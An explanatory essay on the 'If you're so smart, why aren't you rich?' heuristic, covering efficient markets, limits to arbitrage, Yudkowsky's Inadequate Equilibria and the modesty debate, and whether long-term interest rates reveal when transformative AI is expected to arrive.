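# "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?": market prices as a test of unpopular beliefs

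## What the question asks and the economics behind it

"If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" is an American retort to people who claim to know better than everyone else. The reasoning is that knowledge other people lack is often worth money, so someone who has it should have made some money from it. Economists reason similarly about whole markets. The general rule, which can be called the "free-money heuristic", is that if a belief implies an easy profit nobody has taken, the belief is probably wrong. People apply the rule to stock tips, policy proposals, and lately forecasts that AI will soon transform the economy. How much it proves depends on how prices come to contain information and on what the believer could have bought or sold.

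### Where the phrase comes from

The oldest printed example in Barry Popik's collection of early uses, *If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?*, appeared with a drawing of a hobo in an Iowa newspaper on 20 July 1927. The caption says readers will learn next week how to be the richest man in town. The line may have started in vaudeville. Eudora Welty sometimes gets the credit because a boy says it to a roomful of women as he leaves in her 1941 story "Petrified Man", but the joke was old by then. A magazine printed the comeback "If he's so rich, why ain't he smart?" in 1954.

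According to the blogger Rose's *If you are so smart, why aren't you rich?*, a money market manager put the question to the MIT economist Paul Cootner in the 1960s. In *If You're So Smart* (1990), the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey called it "the American Question" and made it a serious objection to experts who offer to steer the economy. McCloskey argued that anyone who knew enough to fine-tune an economy would know where interest rates were going, and could make a fortune in bonds. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2015) excerpts a later McCloskey book in which a man offers to reveal, for a small fee, where a $20 bill is lying on the sidewalk. A prudent adult declines, because a man who knew where the bill was would have picked it up himself.

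McCloskey had seen economists fail the test. In the 1970s, senior professors at the University of Chicago were speculating in bonds, and Milton Friedman told McCloskey that interest rates, then at 6%, were bound to fall. Rates rose to 10%, and "the wise economists lost their shirts", McCloskey told Coy in *If Economists Are So Smart, Why Ain't They Rich?*.

### The banknote on the pavement

Economists have their own joke on the subject. The earliest version in Barry Popik's *If it were a real $20 bill, someone would have picked it* ran in *The Economist* in 1984. A student crossing a university quad with a professor points to a five-pound note on the ground. The professor replies that it can't be there, because somebody would have picked it up by now.

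The professor has a point. There are very few banknotes on pavements, for the reason he gives, and the economist John Kay adds that something that looks like one is probably litter. How likely it is to be real depends on how long it has been there and how many people have walked past. In *Money On The Ground* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander imagines a note that has been lying in the middle of Times Square all week. You are very unlikely to be the first person to see it, as you easily could be with a note somebody had just dropped, so you would have reason to wonder whether somebody had painted it on the ground.

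$100 bills disappear from the ground because people bend down to pick them up, so the professor is wrong to conclude that nobody needs to bend down. The economist Burton Malkiel has a better version, which BusinessLIVE's *STREET DOGS* (2021) quotes: if there are any $100 bills lying around, they will not be there for long.

### The efficient-market hypothesis

The theory behind the joke is the efficient-market hypothesis (EMH), the claim that prices already reflect public information, so trading on that information should not systematically beat the market. Suppose published information shows that a share selling for $10 is worth $12. Traders who notice will buy it, which pushes the price up, and they have reason to keep buying until it reaches $12. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* lists competition, fairly free entry and cheap information as the conditions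 for this.

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, gave the idea its standard form. A market is efficient when prices "fully reflect" the available information. Let Φ be that information, r the return on a share over the next period, and E(r | Φ) the return investors should expect given Φ and the share's risk. The surplus is z = r − E(r | Φ), and in an efficient market its expected value is zero (E(z | Φ) = 0). A single surplus can still be huge, but no trading rule based only on Φ can earn a positive surplus on average. Fama sorted the tests by what Φ contains: past prices alone (the weak form), all public information (semi-strong), or private information as well (strong). The semi-strong form matters most here because people who claim to know better than the market usually reason from public facts.

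This reasoning holds even if prices are sometimes wrong. Malkiel (2003), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, defines an efficient market as one where investors cannot earn above-average returns without accepting above-average risks. He grants that the market made egregious mistakes during the internet bubble, but argues that nobody could reliably have made money from them beforehand.

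According to Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, 67% of actively managed funds investing in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, and 79% did worse in 2025 as a whole. An amateur who says that a big American company is obviously mispriced is claiming to do what most of these professional managers fail to do.

### Why a price can stay wrong

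Fama called the full hypothesis "an extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. It is also hard to test, because any test of whether a price is right also tests the model used to calculate the right price. If shares in small companies earn more than shares in large ones for decades, the market may be underpricing small companies. Or small companies may be riskier in some way that the researcher's formula for a normal return leaves out, and the extra return is payment for that risk. In *Efficient Capital Markets*, a sequel to the 1970 paper, Fama (1991) called this the joint hypothesis problem and judged it a more serious obstacle than uncertainty about trading costs. It affects both sides of the American Question. The person who says a price is wrong is relying on a model of the right price, and the person who got rich may have taken a big risk and been lucky.

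Perfect efficiency also leads to a paradox. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz modelled traders who can either pay to learn something about an asset's return or just watch its price. As more of them pay, the price reflects more of what they have learned, and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market reaches equilibrium when both groups do equally well after costs. This is possible only because random shifts in supply also move the price, so it doesn't fully reveal what the informed traders know. Without those shifts, anyone could infer the information from the price for free, so nobody would pay for it. But then the price would contain no information, and it would be worth somebody's while to pay. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that a workable market has "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which some profit opportunities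 remain, roughly enough to reward the people who search for them. The heuristic is therefore a much stronger objection to claims of easy profit than to claims of profit that takes years of specialised work to find.

Being right may not be enough, because a trader has to be able to hold the position until the price corrects. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive, and economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs and risks that keep traders from profiting from a wrong price. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, give an example with two futures contracts on the same German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one and puts down a deposit of 6,500 marks. If both prices move to 242,500,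 the trader makes 2,500 marks on each contract. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange will require another 5,000 marks immediately, even though the two prices must still meet in the end. A trader who can't find the cash has to close the position at a loss.

The problem is worse when traders manage other people's money. Clients who don't understand the trade see only the losses, and they may withdraw their funds just when the gap between price and value is widest and the opportunity is best. Shleifer and Vishny's result doesn't require clients to be foolish, because someone who can't follow a strategy has little besides past returns to judge it by.

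### The challenge as an argument

The retort can now be set out in full:

1. The belief implies that some price is wrong.
2. Someone who holds the belief can trade on it at scale.
3. They want to.
4. The payoff arrives while they can still hold the position and use the money.
5. Nobody has made such a profit.

So the belief is probably false.

The retort and the joke use the fifth premise differently. The retort relies on one person's bank balance, while the professor on the quad relies on everybody's. The professor's version is usually stronger evidence, because it takes only one passer-by to pick up a note. It is also harder to check, because people who profit have reason to keep quiet. A commenter under Alexander's post, who had worked for a sports betting company, wrote that its partners were making a lot of money from opportunities others had missed, and were in no hurry to disprove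 the EMH because that would only attract competitors.

Invented numbers can illustrate the "probably" in the conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people each think they have found easy money, and 5% of them are right. Suppose also that 80% of those who are right get rich, and that 10% of those who are wrong get rich anyway through luck, an inheritance or a good salary.

| | Rich | Not rich |
|---|---|---|
| Right (50 people) | 40 | 10 |
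| Wrong (950 people) | 95 | 855 |

Of the 865 people who are not rich, 10 were right, or about 1%. Of the 135 who are rich, 40 were right, or about 30%. Being rich is decent evidence that a person was right, but a rich person is still more likely to have been wrong. The 1% is so low largely because only 5% of the whole group were right. Not being rich divides the odds of being right by 4.5, which would lower a 50% chance to about 18%.

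This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that 80% of the people who are right get rich. If only 20% do, someone who isn't rich has a 4.5% chance of having been right, hardly different from the initial 5%. If nobody could trade on the belief, right and wrong believers would get rich equally often, and a lack of wealth would be no evidence of who was right.

### Is it a fair question to ask an academic?

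The economists Donald Boudreaux and David Henderson, who are friends, have argued for years about what is in effect that 80%. Their example is monopsony, an employer's power to pay workers less than they add to the firm's revenue because it faces little competition for them. The law professor Eric Posner had written in the *New York Times* that millions of Americans earn thousands of dollars less than they should. In *Assertions are Cheap*, Boudreaux (2021) replied that underpaid workers are like underpriced shares, and that if Posner believed what he wrote, he should stop writing op-eds and start a company to hire those workers away.

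Henderson had already answered an earlier version of this at Econlib (2013). He thinks the question is perfectly fair for an academic who calls a listed share too cheap, since anyone can buy a share. Hiring people is different because an employer needs many skills besides spotting underpaid workers, and a professor may not want to change careers to exploit one undervalued resource. Henderson learned this in the early 1980s, while working for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. Japan had agreed to limit its car exports to the United States, and he noticed that each imported car was fetching an extra $1,500 to $2,000. He thought of buying cars bound for Guam and diverting them to the mainland, but a wealthy White House lawyer talked him out of it. Even if the loophole was legal, it was the only thing Henderson knew about the car business. He therefore counts the professors' inaction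 as only weak evidence against monopsony, though he suspects Boudreaux is right that there isn't much monopsony.

Boudreaux answered in *I Still Believe That Minimum-Wage Proponents Should be Judged By How Willing* (Cafe Hayek, 2013) that professors who can't run a business can find someone who can. He argued that famous economists such as Paul Krugman have the connections to persuade an entrepreneur and take a stake in the firm. If they can't convince investors who would be risking their own money, he said, they shouldn't try to convince politicians.

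This argument is better than the one about Posner's career. It relies on the failure of every entrepreneur in the country to take the profit, rather than one professor's failure to get rich, but it works only if there is a profit to take. Daniel Kuehn, commenting under Henderson's post, doubted that there was. In the modern theory, employers have power over wages because changing jobs takes time and money. A new firm faces the same frictions, so pay could stay below what workers produce without leaving an easy profit for entrants. Boudreaux replied that all markets are full of frictions and entrepreneurs routinely make money by getting round them. Some do, but that doesn't show that they can get round this one at a profit. If Kuehn is right, the first premise holds, in that wages are too low, but the second fails for everybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, would later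 call such a situation inexploitable but not efficient. Boudreaux allows, in Cafe Hayek's *The American Question* (2020), that not every alleged market failure points to a private profit.

Many people who know something valuable simply want other things more than money. Coy points out that nobody asks Trappist monks why they aren't rich, and that economists who choose universities and government have mostly made a milder version of the same choice. Kuehn added a moral reason, which is that people who object to monopsony may not want to profit from it. That objection applies less to Boudreaux's plan, in which the new employer raises wages. Others have no capital, or too little to withstand losses like those of the trader in German bonds.

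A good deal of knowledge has no market. A historian who has worked out why a medieval kingdom collapsed has nothing to buy or sell. Money also doesn't help much when the payoff would come too late to spend, as with a correct forecast of the end of the world.

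## When an outsider can expect to know better: Inadequate Equilibria and the dispute over modesty

People also use the heuristic where there is no market. They reason that if a treatment worked, doctors would already prescribe it, or that if the central bank were making a huge mistake, its economists would have noticed. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that whether this kind of inference is sound depends on who could have corrected the mistake and what they would have gained by doing so.

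### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

The inference works best for the share price of a large company. Yudkowsky writes that he can't predict a 5% move in Microsoft over the next two months, and neither can his readers. He calls a price efficient relative to you if you can't predict its average change. Such a price can still move, and can even be more likely to rise than to fall. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. The average change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so buying the share gains nothing on average. An executive who has seen next week's results may well be able to predict the average change, so a price that is efficient relative to an amateur can be inefficient relative to an insider.

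House prices are different, because nobody can short a house. To short a share, a trader borrows it, sells it, and buys it back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only go up, and 10,000 fund managers who expect the local oil business to collapse. The managers can refuse to buy, but they can't sell houses they don't own, so the optimists set the price. He calls such a market inexploitable, because an outsider who knows the price is wrong can't profit from it. When prices are wrong, they tend to be too high, since any investor with cash can buy an underpriced house. The claim that houses are overpriced is therefore more believable than the claim that they are underpriced.

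Start-ups have the same problem. Color Labs, which made a photo-sharing app, raised $41 million from investors while practically everyone on the technology forum Hacker News predicted that it would fail. It did, and the team sold itself to Apple for $7 million, but the sceptics had no way to profit from their prediction.

Fees can also keep a wrong price from being corrected. At one point in the 2016 presidential campaign, prices implied that Hillary Clinton had a 60% chance of winning on the betting site PredictIt and an 80% chance on its larger rival Betfair. In principle, a bettor could have backed Clinton on PredictIt for 60 cents and Trump on Betfair for 20, and collected a dollar whoever won. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each bet at $850. Yudkowsky calculated that buying Clinton shares there would have earned him about $30 on average after tax.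 He says that without those obstacles, other bettors would already have closed the gap.

Medicine needs a second concept, adequacy, because patients want health and the people treating them are often competing for something else. Yudkowsky calls a system adequate at, say, saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it already uses every known way of doing so. Adequacy concerns a rate of exchange, such as lives per dollar, while inexploitability concerns one thing that people compete for, such as money or prestige. Researchers can compete so hard for grants that no outsider could win one, and still leave a cheap treatment untried. An outsider might help one patient by trying it, but won't get rich in such a field.

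### How a system stays bad

Yudkowsky gives three main reasons why large improvements don't get made. One is that the person who decides doesn't gain from deciding well. The governors of the Bank of Japan, for example, don't get a million-dollar bonus if the Japanese economy grows by a trillion dollars.

Another is that the people who decide can't get information they can trust, even though somebody has it. The standard example in economics is the used car. The owner of a good car knows it is good, but the owner of a bad one will tell buyers the same thing. Buyers therefore offer less to allow for the risk of getting a bad car, so owners of good cars decide not to sell. A doctor listening to a patient who swears by a home remedy has much the same problem as the buyer.

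The third reason is that a system can have faults in several places at once. In Yudkowsky's simplified model of academia, researchers will take on any project that brings them at least two citations per day of work. Suppose a project would produce 1,000 years of healthy life per dollar but attract few citations. If funders care about health, a single researcher willing to give up citations can solve the problem. But if funders care about prestige, that researcher won't get funding, and a lone funder who does care about health won't find a qualified researcher. Nobody can improve matters by changing course alone. Economists call this an equilibrium, which gives the book its title.

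This model also explains what Yudkowsky calls the Free Energy Fallacy. "Free energy" is his term for an easily available gain. For example, someone notices that an institution whose official job is to cook omelettes cooks terrible ones, and expects to take over by cooking better ones. But the people inside are competing for publications and grants, and good omelettes win neither, so better cooking gives the newcomer no advantage.

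Yudkowsky guesses that in business, too, a person who really does know a better way of doing something won't be able to make money from it 99 times out of 100. The number is offhand, but if it is anywhere near right, a person's lack of wealth is almost no evidence of whether their business idea was an improvement.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example was Japan's monetary policy, which he had called "utterly deranged" in a footnote to one of his papers. He thought the central bank was creating too little money. A friend asked how he could know that, since Japan's ageing population or heavy regulation could explain the slump equally well. Yudkowsky had taken the view from economists' blogs, chiefly Scott Sumner's.

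Yudkowsky couldn't have made money from his belief that the Bank of Japan's policy was bad. Investors also knew it was bad, he argued, so Japanese share prices were already low. Nobody outside the bank could change the policy, and nobody inside it would earn more by doing so, so the mistake could persist without anyone passing up a profit. Japanese shares jumped when the bank's new plans became known, so a trader who saw the change coming could have done well. But that trader would have had to forecast Japanese politics, which is a different skill from knowing which policy was better.

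In 2013 the bank, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, started buying enormous quantities of bonds with newly created money. Yudkowsky reported that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) then grew by 2.3%, after previously falling, and he treated this as confirmation. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett could see no clear change of trend afterwards. He concluded that the figures don't show the dramatic rescue described in the book, though he didn't think the bank was wrong to create more money. Sumner thought the policy had helped, partly because Japan kept growing while the growth of its working-age population slowed sharply, but he called "trillions of dollars" excessive.

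A trend line can't show what would have happened without the new policy. Haba, Izawa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*, simulated that with a large model of the Japanese economy. They estimated that the policy raised real GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average between 2013 and mid-2023, and inflation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. All of them work for the Bank of Japan, so their estimates call for some caution. *Macroeconomic Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy in Japan* used three policy episodes that surprised financial markets, and also found that easing raised output and inflation. Other estimates range down to no detectable effect. In *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy*, a speech he gave as the bank's deputy governor, Himino (2025) said that Japan had left deflation behind after 2013 but that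 the policy had not achieved its 2% inflation target.

Japan's output is very roughly $5 trillion a year, so the estimate by Haba and colleagues comes to about $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or a bit under a trillion dollars over the decade. A bolder policy that reached the inflation target might have gained more, but nobody tried one. On this evidence, Yudkowsky probably picked the right side but exaggerated the stakes. He also claimed that the test had succeeded, which the figures don't support.

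### A hundred and thirty light bulbs

Yudkowsky's other case is medical. His wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. An hour a day in front of a lightbox hadn't helped, but a winter trip to sunny Chile had. So he hung 130 LED bulbs around their home, at a cost of about $600. He had searched for studies of the idea and found none, but he went ahead because he didn't expect researchers to have tried it. His wife's symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015. They were partly under control the following winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

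This is one patient, who knew what the treatment was and hoped it would work. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably for other people, though he thought it worth trying in severe cases that resist the usual treatment.

The dose makes the idea less eccentric than it sounds. The standard treatment is half an hour at 10,000 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), or 5,000 lux-hours a day. Yudkowsky estimated the light in his apartment at about 2,000 lux, so ten hours there would come to 20,000 lux-hours, four times the standard dose if brightness and time can be multiplied. Researchers had not settled what dose a patient needs, which is the kind of gap Yudkowsky would expect. *The Efficacy of Light Therapy in the Treatment of Mood Disorders*, a meta-analysis, found no accepted definition of an adequate dose, and the placebo group in some trials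 received more light than the treated group in others.

Others had thought of lighting a whole room before he did. Swedish clinics commonly treated winter depression in special light rooms, and *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008) reports a randomised trial of them with 50 adults. Symptoms fell by at least half in 13 of the 24 treated patients whose results were available, and in none of the 24 on the waiting list. The people on the waiting list got no placebo, so part of the difference may come from the treated patients' expectations. The trial also included people with mild symptoms and didn't select for people whom a lightbox had failed, so it only indirectly supports what Yudkowsky did at home.

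By his own estimate, the method might help 3% of Americans if it worked, around nine million people. Under a strict reading of the heuristic, he should have been suspicious, since a company could have made a fortune selling the lights. But he didn't have to decide how good medical research is before buying some bulbs. The test was cheap, the likely harm was small, and his wife would know by spring whether she felt better. Those are much of the case for trying the lights, and they would apply even if medicine were in fairly good shape.

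### For and against modesty

In the book, Yudkowsky argues against people who think an outsider should hardly ever reason this way. Their view, epistemic modesty, is that one should defer to experts, or to the average of informed opinion, even when one's own reasoning leads to a different conclusion. Yudkowsky quotes the software developer Hal Finney, who adopted the majority's opinion by default on most questions and wanted good reasons before departing from it.

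The statistical argument for modesty is solid. Suppose ten people estimate the same quantity, each with a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent and as likely to be high as low. The typical error of their average is 10/√10, or about 3.2. Anyone in the group who sticks to a private estimate instead of using the average has a typical error about three times as large. A second argument is based on symmetry. If you conclude that someone reasons badly because they disagree with you, they can conclude the same about you, and the disagreement alone doesn't show who is right.

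Yudkowsky mainly objects that modest people reach their conclusion by asking what sort of person they are, when they should examine the system they are judging. A good reasoner, he says, believes in closet goblins if there are goblins in the closet and not otherwise. A rule of always deferring to experts gives the same answer whether their incentives are good or terrible. Averaging ten people's opinions has the same limitation, because if they all learned the same mistake from one textbook, or would all lose their jobs for correcting it, the average will contain that mistake too.

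Yudkowsky also thinks modest people misjudge how much an outsider is claiming. On Japan's monetary policy, he chose between economists who already disagreed rather than inventing a policy of his own. He compares this to picking the likely winner among four runners in a 50-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it. He expects a person to take sides like this often, to combine other people's ideas into a better solution for themselves perhaps once a year, and to improve substantially on what civilisation knows perhaps twice in a lifetime, if at all.

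*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) argues for modesty. Lewis posted the essay on the rationality forum LessWrong as Thrasymachus, and a commenter who had encouraged him to post it worried that readers would think Yudkowsky was attacking only Lewis's strong version of modesty. Lewis's most useful suggestion is to keep two probabilities for a claim. Someone might give it 80% "by my lights", meaning on their own reading of the evidence, and 60% after allowing for what equally capable people think. The 60% is what they actually believe, but they should usually tell other people the 80%, because anyone who averages numbers that already include other people's opinions will count some of those opinions twice. Keeping both numbers answers the worry that modest people stop thinking for themselves, since they have to work out the first number before they can adjust it.

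Modest people still have to decide whose opinion counts and for how much, which requires some judgement about which experts are reliable. Yudkowsky's questions about incentives help with that judgement, so modest people could use them too.

Peter McCluskey (2017), in a review also titled *Inadequate Equilibria*, took a middle position. He found Yudkowsky's account of excess modesty plausible, in which some people are too anxious about failing and others resent anyone who claims more than their status allows. But he thought Yudkowsky went too far in attacking the "outside view", which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out. Yudkowsky objects that in a new situation it may be unclear which cases are similar. McCluskey preferred the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies unusually accurate forecasters. Tetlock recommends looking for comparisons even when an event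 seems unique, and balancing them against one's own analysis. The book didn't persuade McCluskey that modesty is generally harmful, but he thought it helped identify areas where it is.

### Anyone can find a bad incentive

Cranks can use Yudkowsky's method too. A person who rejects vaccines or relativity can always point to drug companies' profits or physicists' careers as a bad incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts are wrong in 10% of their disputes with outsiders. Suppose also that an ingenious outsider can find a bad incentive in 95% of the cases where the experts are wrong and in 90% of the cases where they are right. Finding one then raises the chance that the experts are wrong from 10% to about 10.5%.

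Yudkowsky acknowledges this, writing that with even slightly relaxed self-scepticism it is "trivial" to argue that almost anything is inadequate. His remedy is to ask what else would be true if the explanation were correct. For example, American infants died of liver damage while a product that could have saved them, Omegaven, was illegal to sell across state lines. A cynic might say that parents don't care very much about newborn babies. If that were true, few parents would have gone to much trouble to get Omegaven, but some drove for hours every month to buy it from a hospital in Boston. So the cynic's explanation is wrong, even though it would account for the deaths.

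He also recommends betting. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of the range where it could be. He lost, and has trusted physicists more since.

This is good advice, but it only helps people who read the results correctly, and in the Japanese case Yudkowsky counted a success that the data didn't show. The tested cases are also a favourable sample. As he admits, a government is most likely to adopt an outsider's most respectable ideas, so the worst ones never face a test. He also reports other misses, including his support for Gary Taubes's theory of obesity and a lost bet about the pace of AI progress. One borrowed opinion about Japan and one patient at home are not enough to show that he, or a reader who copies him, can regularly tell when experts are wrong. Showing that a system has bad incentives removes one reason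 to think the outsider is mistaken, but the outsider still needs a good argument about the subject itself, such as monetary policy or depression.

### Where the retort still works

The book mostly weakens the second and third premises of "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?", which are that believers can trade on what they know and that they want to. People who knew that Color Labs would fail had nothing to sell. The researcher who could find a better treatment may prefer citations, and the central banker is paid the same whether the policy is good or bad. The Japanese case also avoids the first premise, because share prices already reflected the bad policy and Yudkowsky wasn't claiming that any price was wrong.

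Yudkowsky accepts the retort when it is aimed at anyone who claims to beat a large, liquid stock market. If your uncle says he tripled his money last year through skill, Yudkowsky advises assuming that he was lucky or took a hidden risk. But he defers to the market only on the short-term prices of heavily traded assets relative to one another, such as one S&P 500 share against another over three months. Investors usually judge stock-pickers against the stock market, and they see the results quickly. Yudkowsky thinks it much less obvious that bonds as a whole are sensibly priced relative to shares as a whole, and he doesn't extend his confidence to prices that depend on the state of the economy in thirty years.

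## What interest rates say about when transformative AI will arrive

In January 2023 three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the interest rate on 30-year government bonds is evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They wrote that long-term interest rates would be far higher if investors expected it soon. They concluded that either it was probably decades away, or bonds were badly overpriced and people who recognized this could make a lot of money.

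### Why growth and doom both raise rates

The argument uses the real interest rate, which is what remains after subtracting expected inflation. Inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, show it fairly directly. Economists relate it to growth with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, and g is the growth rate of the economy, or more exactly of consumption. The discount rate ρ (rho) covers both impatience and the chance of dying before the money arrives. The parameter σ (sigma) measures how much people want to even out their spending over time. The larger it is, the faster an extra dollar loses value to somebody who is getting richer.

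The rule comes from asking when a person would lend a dollar for a year. Suppose they consume c this year and c(1 + g) next year, and that an extra dollar is worth c^(−σ) to someone consuming c. They break even on lending when the 1 + r dollars they get back are worth as much to them as the dollar they lent, which happens when 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ. This is close to the formula above when the rates are small.

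With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be 30% richer next year have little reason to save and good reason to borrow against their future income. They can't all borrow at once, so the rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend.

The prospect of extinction also raises interest rates, through ρ. Chow and colleagues imagine a 50% chance that everyone will be dead by next year, with unchanged incomes if they survive. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest would repay $5 on average, so borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add about two percentage points to r.

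Some evidence supports both halves of this argument. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth, although the data cover only a few decades and the periods overlap. The evidence on death comes from individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results make the mechanism believable, but nobody has observed how a bond market prices the risk of human extinction.

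### What short timelines would do to bonds

Chow and colleagues quantified the argument using forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. If it arrives, they assume a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. If it doesn't arrive, the economy keeps growing at 1.8% a year.

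With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. Under Cotra's timelines it gives 5.9%. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and it had been below zero that March. Other timelines give these increases over the rate with no transformative AI:

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
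| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Real rates in the data had never gone above 5%, so a jump of 13 points would have been hard to miss. Whether people expect the AI to be friendly hardly affects the rate, which rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% as the chance of extinction goes from 0% to 100%. Bonds are therefore a broader gauge than shares, whose prices might rise if people expect an AI boom and fall if they fear a disaster.

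Even without AI, the model predicts an interest rate of 2.8%, well above the actual 1.6%. Chow and colleagues say simple models of this kind usually predict rates that are too high, and they rely instead on how much AI changes the prediction. That is reasonable, but it runs into the joint hypothesis problem, because a low rate is evidence about AI only if the model gets that change roughly right.

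Chow and colleagues preferred to think that the market was right. As an example of what investors can work out, they cited the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed that lithium producers' shares had shot up after hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the government had not said that the bombs used lithium. But this example concerns a few companies over a few months, and they themselves called for more tests of how well markets forecast over longer periods.

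If the market was wrong, there was a lot of money to be made. They calculated that a three-point rise in long-term rates would take roughly $1 trillion off the value of privately held US Treasury bonds. They suggested that people with short timelines bet on such a rise, or borrow cheaply and spend the money on good causes now. The bet pays as soon as other investors change their minds, so nobody has to wait for transformative AI. That meets much of the retort's fourth premise, that the payoff arrives in time to use, though the premise still fails if AI kills everybody before the market notices.

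An academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), followed that November. It shows that the link between growth and interest rates holds in several families of economic models, including ones where people can't insure against every risk. It also estimates real interest rates in 89 countries by subtracting professional forecasters' inflation expectations from ordinary bond yields, and these rates again rise with expected growth. To better isolate the effect of expected growth on interest rates, the paper uses bursts of valuable patents, which change expected growth for reasons that have little to do with interest rates. This improves the evidence on ordinary growth, but no country in the data had an expected growth rate of 30% a year.

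### Reasons the formula could fail

The formula treats the economy as one person who gets all the gains. If only a small elite expects to become very rich, everyone else may keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the elite's wish to spend would have the most effect on prices. They add that growth of 30% could hardly happen without benefiting the wider economy. The first reply is stronger, but it assumes that the people who get rich from AI are also the ones who set the price of safe bonds.

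In a model by Caleb Maresca, transformative AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero (Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026, reproduces the abstract). AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. Others, who depend more on their wages, may expect to consume less even as the economy booms, so they are willing to hold safe bonds at very low rates. The extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20%. In such an economy, bond yields could be low even if investors expected transformative AI.

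An earlier model by Maresca, from 2025, gives the opposite result. The amount of AI labour each household will control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households race to accumulate wealth beforehand. Owning capital brings a claim on that future labour as well as an income, so loans have to pay a high rate to compete. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Both models include unequal gains, but whether rates rise or fall also depends on what wealth will buy and who holds the bonds.

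Uncertainty is another reason to save. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the bond investment company PIMCO, suggests that AI could lower rates because workers who think it might take their jobs may save more. When Chow and colleagues added a 20% chance of long-run economic stagnation to their model, Cotra's timelines still raised the rate, but by 2.1 percentage points instead of about 3. Unlike fear of extinction, fear of a catastrophe that people would survive can also push rates down, because survivors would need their savings.

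Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean either more of the same goods or new ones. If AI produced a drug that added decades to life, even a much richer person would have a good use for another dollar, and might save now to buy the drug.

These objections weaken the inference from low rates to long timelines, especially if transformative AI means fast growth with unequal gains and a lot of uncertainty about jobs. They don't reconcile every short timeline with low rates, because an investor who was sure of extinction within five years would still have no reason to buy a 30-year bond.

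### How bonds have moved on AI news

Because so many things affect the level of interest rates, some economists have looked at how rates change when AI news arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Bond yields fell after these releases, although the simple theory predicts that they rise when AI turns out better than expected. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-linked yields fell too.

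To see whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Random dates gave a result this extreme about 4% of the time when they looked at 15 trading days on either side of a release and allowed for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is not very convincing. The pattern was stronger when they sorted the releases using the forecasting website Metaculus. Most of the fall in yields came around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner than before. Yields didn't change significantly around the other 13, after which forecasters expected it later.

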